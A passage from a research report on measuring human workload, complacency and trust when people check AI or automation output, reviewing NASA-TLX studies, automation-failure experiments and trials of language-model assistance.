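People misread the reversed performance scale. NASA tells participants in its instructions that the order "has been confusing for some people", and Taylor's (2026) dissertation on the questionnaire's design, *Tipping the Scales*, found that the reversal causes confusion and wrong answers. Some short forms try to reduce this with plainer labels. The Inclusive Interaction Lab's *RAW-NASA-TLX Questionnaire*, for example, labels the scale from "Perfect" to "Failure".

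One wrong rating can change the result substantially. If Mara thought she had done well with the AI but marked 80 instead of 20 for performance, her raw score would be 42.5, and the gap between working with and without AI would shrink from 12.5 points to 2.5. To catch such mistakes, an evaluator can look for people whose performance rating conflicts with their other answers, or ask participants to describe in words how well they think they did.

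Even when people read the performance scale correctly, it measures how successful they think they were. Someone who misses a planted error but feels pleased with the result gets a lower workload score. This could easily happen in an AI trial, since people's confidence rose in Shaw and Nave's experiments even when the chatbot was wrong. Researchers have to score the work itself to find out how well people did.

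### When to ask, and whom to compare

Hart and Staveland warn that people soon forget how a task felt, because each moment's experience gives way to the next. A single rating at the end of a long session is also hard to interpret. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates the peak, average and accumulated workload of a task, and an overall rating mixes the three in unknown proportions. Someone who found three tasks easy and then struggled with the fourth for an hour might give the session almost any rating.

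It is usually better to ask for ratings after each task. In NASA's tests, the six ratings took people less than a minute, and the paired comparisons took no more than two minutes for each type of task. When interrupting people would disrupt the work, they can rate it afterwards while watching a replay. In a helicopter simulation and a simulation of supervisory control (overseeing an automated system), ratings made this way correlated highly with ratings given at the time. For a long session with a chatbot, a screen recording might serve as the replay.

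Everyone should fill in the form the same way, either on paper or on a computer. In one of Hart and Staveland's experiments, ratings were about seven points higher on a computer than on paper. If the unaided group answered on a computer and the AI group on paper, that difference alone could produce more than half of the fall in Mara's raw score.

Comparing each person's ratings of different tasks, rather than ratings from different people, removes a lot of noise, because Hart and Staveland found that people disagree widely about how high to rate a task but agree fairly well on which tasks are more demanding. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 54 people wrote three emails from attachments of varying difficulty. An attachment with more details to extract raised the average raw score by only five points out of 100, but the experiment could detect this because everyone rated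 every version. People's scores for the ordinary version had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so an experiment that gave each version to a different group would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference.

Comparing people with themselves often isn't possible in an uplift trial. Someone who has solved a problem with AI can't then solve it for the first time without AI, and a second, similar problem will be easier because of what they learned from the first. Having half the participants start with AI and half without balances the effect of practice on average, but not if people learn more from one condition than from the other.

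When the groups have to be separate, a *reference task* helps. Everyone does the same short job without AI at the start and rates it, and the evaluator compares each later rating with that person's first one. Hart and Staveland recommend choosing a reference task that resembles the real one, since a typing exercise does little to prepare people to rate a laboratory protocol. The reference task also gives people a shared idea of what a high or low score means. Without it, their ratings may depend on what they did just before.

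### Adding questions about checking, confusion and confidence

None of the six scales separates the effort of checking from the effort of writing, which is the main thing an evaluator would want to know about Ines and Paul. The obvious solution is to add questions. Three would be particularly useful:

- **Checking effort:** "How hard did you work to make sure the result was correct?" This wording suits people with and without AI, whereas a question about checking the AI's output would leave the unaided group with nothing to answer.
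- **Confusion:** "How often were you unsure what to do next?" Frustration is a poor substitute, because people can be annoyed by a slow tool while knowing exactly what they are doing.
- **Confidence:** "How likely is it that your result is correct, from 0 to 100%?" The evaluator can compare the answers with the share of results that really were correct.

Hart asks researchers who add, drop or reword scales to test the new version before relying on it, and complains that many still call the result "NASA-TLX" when it has little in common with the original. *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)* (Helton, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of one such version. It replaced frustration and performance with emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance, and the new set of questions fitted together better as a measure of workload. Monitoring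 one's performance is close to checking, so people can probably rate how demanding checking is. But making the same swap would lose the frustration scale, the only one that got worse for Mara. It is safer to keep the original six scales, put the new questions after them and leave the new ratings out of the total.

Asking people about checking may also remind them to check. If they answer the question after every task, they may become more careful than they would be in ordinary use, so it may be better to ask only once, at the end. Paul may also say that he checked when he didn't, so researchers need to compare his answer with a log of whether he opened the inspection report.

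### The dispute over validity

Babaei and colleagues doubt that the TLX should be the default in research on human-computer interaction, partly because researchers haven't agreed on what it measures. They cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In 75 papers from CHI, the field's main conference, they found 22 terms for what the TLX was supposed to measure, including difficulty and cognitive load. Fourteen of the papers had altered the scales, and only 16 stated whether the scores were raw or weighted. They also cite another researcher's suggestion that the TLX became popular partly because it had NASA's name on it.

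They also ran an experiment in which 98 people typed sentences with a single key, pressing it when a moving highlight reached the right group of letters. The highlight stayed on each group for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People with the hard version needed about twice as many highlight steps per character (11.8 against 5.6), which the researchers took as proof that it was harder. Yet the average raw TLX score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, a difference that could be due to chance.

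This is weaker evidence than it looks. The hard version had twice as many steps, but each took half as long, so the total time was about the same. On average, people in both versions took nearly six seconds per character, or about two words a minute. The fast highlight may still have been more stressful, but the similar ratings aren't obviously wrong. Each person also rated only one version, with no reference task, which Babaei and colleagues acknowledge makes the scales prone to miss differences. Given the spread of scores they report and groups of about 49, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around ten points or more.

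Hart had described this difficulty nearly 20 years earlier. When ratings don't change, it is almost impossible to know whether the questionnaire missed a real difference in workload or there was none.

The main evidence for the questionnaire is that it detects differences in difficulty that experimenters create on purpose. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, six men did 13 kinds of task, and the average score in one simulated control job rose from 47 in its easiest version to 73 in its hardest. In a separate experiment, ratings of the same tasks four weeks apart correlated at 0.83. In a later survey of 550 studies, Hart judged the TLX reliably sensitive across many fields, although she was assessing her own invention and did not pick the studies at random. Kuo and colleagues provide more independent evidence from the kind of work that Babaei and colleagues care about. People wrote emails,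 shopped on a website or questioned a chatbot, and in all three tasks they gave higher scores to both versions that the researchers had made harder.

The two sides also interpret the link between workload and performance differently. In the typing experiment, higher workload went with slower typing, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.23). Babaei and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the TLX to predict how well people will do. Hart agrees that workload and performance don't always change together and considers this the reason for measuring both, since a person may perform well under unacceptable strain, or find it exhausting to watch a screen on which nothing happens.

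They differ more sharply over the separate scales. Hart considers them one of the questionnaire's main strengths because they help locate the source of a problem. Babaei and colleagues reply that the developers picked the scales because they correlated with overall workload, not because they had a theory that workload has six parts. They add that learning that a design is frustrating doesn't tell anyone how to fix it. The scales do tend to move together; effort and frustration correlated at 0.69 in the validation study. It is therefore more interesting when they diverge, as Mara's did, but explaining why requires looking at what she was doing.

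A fall in score from 45 to 32.5 does not mean "28% less work", because the steps on the scale may not be equal. Babaei and colleagues recommend statistical methods that use only the order of the ratings, or that model the uneven steps. There is also no agreed score at which workload becomes too high. One review they cite found an average score of 42 across 556 papers, and another found two groups of people who scored 12 and 15 after doing nothing but waiting.

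### Other ways to measure workload

*Cognitive-load scales* come from educational psychology and are meant for learners. They build on a theory that distinguishes *intrinsic* load, which comes from the difficulty of the material, from *extraneous* load, which comes from its presentation. A model adds extraneous load if it surrounds a correct answer with two pages of padding. The theory originally included a third kind, *germane* load, the effort of building understanding, but its originator later stopped treating it as a separate category. Babaei and colleagues advise against using the TLX to measure cognitive load and point to questionnaires designed for that purpose, such as a ten-item one by Leppink and colleagues.

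These scales are worth considering when the evaluator cares about what people learn. In *AI as Extraherics*, Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024) argue that some AI systems should deliberately raise germane load by asking users questions or offering other points of view. A successful system of this kind might get a worse effort rating than one that just gives the answer.

A *secondary task* measures workload without asking people how they feel. While they work, they also do something simple, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slower responses suggest that the main task is taking up more of their attention. But the extra task adds to the workload, as Kuo and colleagues point out. It would also interrupt the careful reading that checking depends on.

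*Physiological measures* include heart activity, pupil size and electrical signals from the brain. They can follow changes from moment to moment, but they need special equipment, and researchers don't agree on which signals are most reliable. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is a cheaper way to follow changes over time. People answer a single question repeatedly during the task.

None of these alone would distinguish Ines from Paul. Paul might respond quickly to the tone because the AI had done the hard part or because he wasn't checking anything. An eye tracker might distinguish them, but only by recording whether he had looked at the inspection report, which has nothing to do with workload.

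### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues collected their human ratings to test whether a language model could predict them. In their approach, called Synthetic TLX, an AI agent works through the task and then predicts the six ratings a person would give. They tried four sets of instructions for the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent either read a description of the task or carried it out, and it answered either as an AI or in the role of a person. Its predictions were closest to the human ratings when it carried out the task in the role of a person.

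The agent's ratings correlated best with the human averages, at 0.834, on the task of questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. That correlation probably overstates the agent's accuracy because it covers all six scales together, so it is partly due to easy predictions, such as low physical demand for typing. The agent's ratings were also far from the overall human level on some tasks. People's ratings of the ordinary email task averaged 48 out of 100, while the agent's averaged less than 10. Kuo and colleagues show that rescaling the forecasts with human data reduces such errors, but this requires collecting that data.

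The agent correctly rated both altered versions of each task as harder than the ordinary one, but it did not reliably rank the two. On the shopping website, people found it more demanding when the design hid information they needed than when the purchase itself was more complicated. The agent predicted the opposite, and seems to have missed one of the irritations, product names that appeared only when the pointer was over them. It also reversed the order for the emails, but the difference between the human ratings there was small enough that it could be due to chance.

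Kuo and colleagues suggest using forecasts to improve a design before testing it with participants, not as a replacement for human studies. An evaluator could similarly use them to find confusing instructions, for example, before a trial begins. Forecasts are much less suitable for comparing two AI systems that burden users in different ways.

The forecasts also can't replace ratings from the people whose reliance is in question. The researchers offered a bonus for careful work and excluded 26 submissions that didn't show genuine effort, including emails finished too quickly and shopping trips that ended with the wrong items. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means they tested the forecasts against people who had mostly tried hard. An evaluator worried about complacency also needs ratings from the people the researchers excluded.

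## Workload, trust and missed failures in automation research

Pilots and plant operators spend much of their time watching machines that rarely go wrong, so researchers were studying missed machine errors decades before people used language models. In a typical experiment, they make the automation fail on purpose and record who notices. Many also ask participants to rate their workload. Low ratings accompanied missed failures in some of these experiments and good performance in others.

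### The first complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that people become worse at catching failures once they settle into working with automation. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, describe that study's design. Twenty-four non-pilots used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine systems for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one.

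The automation detected 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5%) at its high setting and nine (56.25%) at its low setting. For one group, the setting stayed constant, high for half of them and low for the rest. For the other group, it switched every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant setting were much worse at catching the automation's failures than those whose setting switched.

The main comparison was between automation with steady reliability and automation whose reliability changed, though people often remember this result as showing that reliable automation makes people complacent. Average reliability was about 72% for both groups, so the overall error rate can't explain the difference. People probably kept checking the changing system because they never formed a settled idea of how reliable it was.

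In a second experiment, 16 people did only the monitoring task. They caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The failures were evidently easy enough to see when people had nothing else to do.

Follow-up studies tried several remedies. Experience didn't help much, since pilots missed failures in a similar way. Doubling manual practice from 30 to 60 minutes didn't help either. A short return to manual work did help. In an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy, where the automation was 87.5% reliable throughout, people who were made to take over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session caught more of the automation's failures afterwards.

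Driving research also suggests that competing tasks matter. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, reports that drivers who turn to other activities lose track of the traffic more with automation than when they drive manually. Findings on workload are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found poor levels of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

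This is a reason for evaluators to be careful with simplified trials. Paul may check far more when he has one report to summarise in a quiet room than on a day when four reports are due.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains complacency in terms of attention. People with several tasks can't watch everything, so they shift their attention towards the manual tasks, which soon go wrong if neglected, and away from the automated ones, which usually carry on. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise this account and add that the shift may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. It still means that people notice the automation's errors late or not at all.

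The review explains automation bias in a similar way. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have paid too little attention to the information that contradicted it.

People can look at something without paying attention to it. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether people missed failures because the automated display was at the edge of the screen. Moving it to the centre made no difference. But in several eye-tracking studies, people who missed failures did look at the automated display less. These findings can both be true if some people don't look and others look without taking much in. Even if a log showed that Paul opened the inspection report, he might not have taken much of it in.

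This account makes workload ratings harder to interpret, because it predicts complacency in busy people. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished complacency from boredom and low workload, and in their experiments it appeared only when people had other tasks. But Singh and colleagues cite another study, which concluded that low workload could lead to complacency. The two views are compatible if people put little effort into watching the automation and a lot into their other tasks. A single NASA-TLX rating for the whole session would cover both kinds of effort, so a complacent user might well report a high workload.

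### Falling ratings in the same simulation

Singh and some of the same colleagues later gave people the NASA-TLX in three experiments with the flight simulation. In the first, people caught fewer failures as the sessions went on. In the second, people rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration lower after the session than before it.

These results don't establish that people missed more failures because they relaxed. Ratings often fall with practice, and these are group averages from separate experiments, which don't show that the people whose ratings fell the most also missed the most failures.

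The third experiment gives more reason to doubt effort ratings, because feedback on performance changed them. People who were told they had succeeded rated their effort lower afterwards, and those who were told they had failed rated their own performance worse. Feedback had no overall effect on how many failures people caught, although it did affect how that number changed from one session to the next. A chatbot that praises its users might lower their effort ratings too.

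### More automation and worse recovery

Most of these experiments compared different versions of one automated task. A broader question is what happens as automation takes over more of the job. What researchers call the *degree of automation* rises when a system does more at a given stage of the work or moves on to a later stage. In a hospital, for example, a system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or carry the treatment out.

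In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend what they call the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to this effect, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes things worse when it fails. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated how each outcome correlated with that ranking. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose consistently with more automation, and −1 means it fell consistently.

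| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on in the system and what is likely to happen next.

Lower workload can therefore accompany both better routine work and worse recovery. A 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues showed the full pattern, with strong correlations for all four outcomes. An evaluator who saw only its workload ratings and routine results would have recommended the most automated version.

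The workload result is the weakest of the four and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Workload fell strongly with more automation in six of the 12 experiments, showed no relationship with it in four and rose strongly in two. In one of the experiments that showed no relationship, by Reichenbach and colleagues, more automation still went with better routine performance and worse recovery from failures. So people can become less able to cope with a breakdown without feeling any change in workload.

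The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure seems to come from only two of the six, so it is weak evidence, but the idea behind it is plausible. Deciding what to write keeps Ines familiar with the report. She still does this when a model finds the relevant passages for her, but not when it hands her a finished summary.

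The recovery results also concern a different problem from the one Ines and Paul face, because they measure how well people did a task by hand after the automation had stopped completely. People notice when a chatbot stops responding, but they can easily miss a wrong figure in a fluent draft. The meta-analysis instead counted failures to notice wrong advice under situation awareness, grouped with direct tests of what people knew.

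### The nuclear control room dispute

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling a valve that failed to close, and their measured situation awareness improved. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

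Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve, while the computer support kept working and may even have helped the crews. They also object that the study didn't measure routine performance and perhaps had too few crews to detect a difference. Their first objection is the most serious, since the model is about what happens when the automation itself fails.

The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them more out of touch with the process, though their performance did not. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. But if the crews handled the valve equally well, their ratings may have reflected a loss of involvement that did no harm on that occasion.

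In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers shouldn't expect to deduce from earlier data how people will perform in them. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to real work. These numbers may also not hold for people who use language models.

### When lower workload was not complacency

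Work can also become easier because checking becomes easier. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and hazards such as thunderstorms changed these values. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle, which people could accept or reject in favour of the other.

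Everyone saw the adviser's final scores for both vehicles. Half also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The adviser's information was accurate either 65% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. When the information was inaccurate, the adviser had left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect, which sometimes led it to recommend the wrong vehicle.

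| | Scores only | Scores and workings |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (weighted NASA-TLX) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Time per correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.94 |

To score a hit, people had to accept a correct recommendation and correctly judge whether the information behind it was accurate. People who saw the workings therefore accepted good advice with a better understanding of it. They also took less time and had a slightly lower workload, by about a third of a standard deviation.

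Overall, people caught no more of the bad advice when they saw the adviser's workings than when they didn't. With the more reliable adviser, they caught 65% of the wrong recommendations with the workings and 67% without. They seem to have used the extra information to save time rather than to catch more errors.

People may also have been more complacent with the more reliable adviser. Among those who saw the workings, people with the less reliable adviser caught 76% of its wrong recommendations, while people with the more reliable one caught only 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the workings less closely when the adviser was usually right, but the evidence is thin. A direct comparison of these two groups found a significant difference, but the broader analysis found no significant effect of reliability, either alone or in combination with transparency. Each person with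 the more reliable adviser also had at most 12 wrong recommendations to catch, so individual catch rates were imprecise.

The catch rate did not fall with workload, so the lower workload was not a sign of complacency here. The workload ratings alone could not have shown this. The experiment also had no group working without the adviser, so it can't show whether the adviser made people better at the task.

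Transparency may help less when automation acts by itself. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found benefits from transparency for automation that ran individual components, but not for automation that took over the steps of a procedure. The second kind is closer to an AI agent that carries out a long task and reports back.

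### What complacency and trust questionnaires predict

The standard questionnaire for identifying in advance people who may be more prone to complacency is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which dates from 1993. It asks people how much they agree with statements about everyday machines, such as that depositing money at a cash machine feels safer than depositing it with a human teller. Its developers reported that people's answers were consistent across questions and stable over time.

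Consistent answers to a complacency questionnaire do not necessarily predict behaviour. Lee and See mention an odd result in which people with high scores caught more failures than people with low scores. Singh and colleagues say the attitude leads to complacent behaviour only in certain circumstances, such as when someone is tired, overloaded or new to the equipment. That would explain a weak link between scores and behaviour, but not one in the opposite direction.

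Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people online the old questionnaire and ten new statements. They expected the old questions to fall into the four groups its developers had described, which included trust and safety, but the questions fitted neither those groups nor a single scale well. Four of the original 16 questions were unavailable, which may have contributed to the poor fit. The new statements formed two groups, one about using automation to lighten a heavy workload and the other about whether automation is worth monitoring once it is running.

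The researchers then asked people to imagine being very busy in situations such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would monitor the automation. Answers to the old questionnaire (a correlation of −0.08) and to the statements about lightening workload (−0.07) hardly predicted this. Answers to the monitoring statements predicted it better (−0.38), with people who agreed that constant monitoring is a waste of time saying they would monitor less.

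That is not very surprising, since both sets of questions cover nearly the same thing in the same survey. Even so, the answers to one set explained only about 14% of the variation in the other. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured imagined behaviour and recommend testing the scale with eye tracking or real failures. An evaluator shouldn't use the scale to screen overseers until someone has tested it that way.

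The split between the two groups of statements is more useful than the scale itself. Wanting to hand work to a machine and not wanting to watch it are different attitudes, and they were only weakly related (0.14). Ines and Paul were equally happy to let the model write the draft.

Trust questionnaires have a similar limitation. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that different measures capture different things. Questions asked before people use a system mostly measure their general disposition to trust, which matters less as they gain experience. Questions asked during or after use can capture their opinion of that system, while recording whether they use it captures behaviour. Many researchers also write their own questions without testing them first.

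Trust ratings can still reflect how good a system is. In the vehicle experiment, average trust was 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable adviser and 2.30 for the less reliable one. But people can notice that a system has become better or worse without noticing its mistakes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier work by Merritt and others in which changes in people's trust and in their estimates of reliability did not predict how many failures they identified.

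Trust seems to be a better predictor of whether people hand over a task in the first place, particularly when researchers compare it with self-confidence. In a study by De Vries and colleagues, as described by Zhang and colleagues, the difference between people's trust in the system and their confidence in themselves strongly predicted which of the two they put in control. An evaluator who wants to know who will use an AI system could reasonably ask about both trust and self-confidence, but planting errors is still a better way to test who will catch the system's mistakes.

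### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Many experimenters call people complacent when they miss a failure or respond to it too slowly. Merritt and colleagues describe the objection that this is circular. If a missed failure is the only evidence of complacency, complacency can't explain why the person missed it. The person might have looked at the right moment and misunderstood what they saw, or the failure might have been too hard to detect.

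Researchers usually respond by comparing how often people check with how often they should. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found broad agreement that complacency involves checking less than some standard requires, and that this results in a performance failure. By that definition, Paul was not complacent when he skipped the checks, because the draft had no errors. This report's definition does not require a failure, so that an evaluator can identify complacency before it does any damage.

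An example shows why the standard matters. Suppose someone checks an automated system every *T* hours. Each check costs *c*, the system fails *f* times an hour on average, and an unnoticed failure does *h* worth of harm per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for an average of half the interval between checks, so:

Total cost per hour = *c* ÷ *T* + *f* × *h* × *T* ÷ 2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*f* × *h*)). If a check counts as a loss of 1, a failure counts as a loss of 16 an hour, and the system fails once every eight hours, the person should check every hour. If it fails once every 32 hours, they should check every two hours.

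Now suppose an experimenter counts a failure as missed when the person doesn't notice it within 30 minutes. The person who checks every hour misses half the failures, and the person who checks every two hours misses three-quarters. Both are checking exactly as often as they should, but both look complacent, and the one with the more reliable system looks worse.

Researchers sometimes make a similar inference when they clean their data. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes into two categories with suggestions from an on-screen aid. In one condition the aid was right 82% of the time. The researchers excluded four students who got most of the difficult shapes wrong when this aid was wrong, taking this as a sign that they weren't engaged. That may be true, but engaged students could have made the same errors. Anyone who was less than 82% accurate on those shapes without the aid,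 and couldn't tell when it was wrong, would have done best by always following it, including on the shapes it got wrong.

The optimal rate of checking is harder to measure than to define. People in an experiment have to learn how often the system fails, and they may have seen too few failures to know. The rate also depends on what they neglect while checking and how much those other tasks matter, so someone who misses a failure because they were preventing a worse one elsewhere has not been complacent.

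How often people check is easier to record. Gegoff and colleagues suggest hiding each piece of information until the person uncovers it, which would leave a record of every check. In Paul's case, each page of the inspection report could stay hidden until he clicks on it. The evaluator could then report that he had looked up two of the twelve figures, but would still need to know the model's error rate and how serious a mistake would be to judge whether two was too few.

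## What effort ratings show when people work with language models

The evidence on workload ratings is as mixed for language models as for automation, and it is harder to interpret because few studies that measured effort also counted how many of the model's mistakes people accepted.

### Less effort in the same time

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, gave 836 people short tasks such as explaining how to boil an egg, summarising an article or finding ten other words for "enjoy". They randomly assigned people to work alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot next to the task. A second sample of 401 people read the tasks and predicted how long the tasks would take. The researchers preregistered their plan.

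People expected the chatbot to save them about 69 seconds per task, and a "highly intelligent" human helper to save them about 17 seconds. But on average, people with the chatbot took about as long as people without it. The predictions for working alone were accurate, but tasks with the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted. Yu and colleagues call this the *speedup illusion*.

People found the work easier with the chatbot. After each task, they answered five of the six NASA-TLX questions (all except physical demand) on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 0.61 points lower with the chatbot, which would be about ten points on the usual 0-to-100 scale. Across all the tasks, time spent on a task and rated workload were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.26). People who pasted the task straight into the chatbot reported slightly less workload than those who wrote their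 own prompt, but they did not finish sooner.

This looks more like real relief than complacency. The researchers threw out answers that were wrong, careless or off the point, and there were fewer of these with the chatbot (4.0%) than without it (6.3%), so the easier work didn't come with obviously worse answers. On the harder half of the tasks, the chatbot made people more comfortable and also saved them about 26 seconds.

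But the study did not measure how many wrong chatbot answers people accepted, and it threw out wrong answers, which removed the cases that would have shown this. The tasks also gave people few mistakes to catch, so Paul would probably have done as well as Ines on them. Part of the drop in workload may also come from the performance question, if people were pleased with the result.

On one logic puzzle, by contrast, people with the chatbot took nearly two minutes longer than those without, although people had predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes. They spent most of the extra time reading. GPT-4o tended to give long answers full of logical symbols, and one user complained that it was "getting a bit abstruse".

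### When people choose whether to use AI

The same group ran three more experiments with 2,691 people, which Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, describe. In one of them, chance again decided who worked with AI. The results were close to the earlier ones, and they show where people's predictions went wrong:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
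| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Workload alone (out of 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Workload with AI (out of 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People knew how long they would take alone but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. For workload, they knew how little effort the task would take with AI but overestimated how hard it would be alone. On the easiest tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower, mainly because writing a prompt took time.

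In another of the experiments, people could choose whether to use AI, and the workload result reversed. Those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99).

AI users probably report more effort because people turn to AI when they find a task hard. Suppose one person would rate the effort of a task 3.0 alone and 2.4 with AI, while another finds it easy and rates it 1.9 alone. If only the first person uses AI, the AI user reports more effort, even though AI lowered their rating by 0.6 points. The result held after accounting for how much people enjoy thinking, but that doesn't capture how hard a particular person finds a particular task.

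Workload ratings from AI users and non-users in an ordinary workplace are comparable only if something other than the workers' own choice decides who gets the AI.

Using AI did not correct people's expectations either. In the last experiment, people did two tasks with or without AI, then chose whether to use it for two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. If Paul finds drafting with AI pleasant, he will probably do more of it whether or not it saves him time.

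These three experiments compared time, effort and the choice to use AI, so they provide little evidence about how many errors people accepted. Some people chose AI for a sum like 27 + 56, and the results suggest that people who do this aren't carefully calculating what it saves them.

### Felt speed and measured speed in software

Professional developers misjudged their speed on much longer tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far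 behind today's models.

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results come to:

- **Forecast before starting:** 76 minutes with AI
- **Impression after the study:** 80 minutes with AI
- **Measured:** 119 minutes with AI

The measured slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving that developers thought they had made. They believed they had been faster even though they had recorded the time for each job themselves.

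The developers do not seem to have been especially complacent. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and most said they made major changes to clean it up. But someone can reject more than half of an AI's output and still overestimate how much it helps. Becker and colleagues don't report how much wrong code developers accepted. The closest measure is how long developers spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed their work, and this differed little with and without AI. That suggests they didn't let through many more mistakes with AI, at least of the kind reviewers notice.

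The developers may have felt faster because, as Yu and colleagues suspect, people mistake saved effort for saved time. Consistent with this, some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using the AI code editor. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers had traded speed for ease but judged the evidence unclear. The evidence came from what developers said and did, so there is no workload score to compare with the times.

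The slowdown is probably out of date. A follow-up study that began in August 2025 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the developers who benefited most were avoiding the trial.

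Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and effort was a large part of the reason. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

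If a trial leaves out the people and tasks for which AI brings the most relief, it will underestimate the average difference in workload, just as it underestimates the difference in time. METR probably made this problem worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Asking people how much they have gained avoids the dropout problem but brings back the illusion. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have given too much weight to that trial's 2025 result.

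METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The survey's main questions were about value and speed, not about mistakes people had accepted.

### Equal workload and unequal scores

In Yu's experiments, workload fell without much gain in speed. Performance can also change while workload ratings hardly move. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems of the kind used in the US law school admission test. Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem. Some saw only its answer, some also saw a short summary of its reasoning, and some saw its full *reasoning trace*, the long text a model produces as it works towards an answer. People in the full-trace group had to click a button to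 see the final answer.

| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

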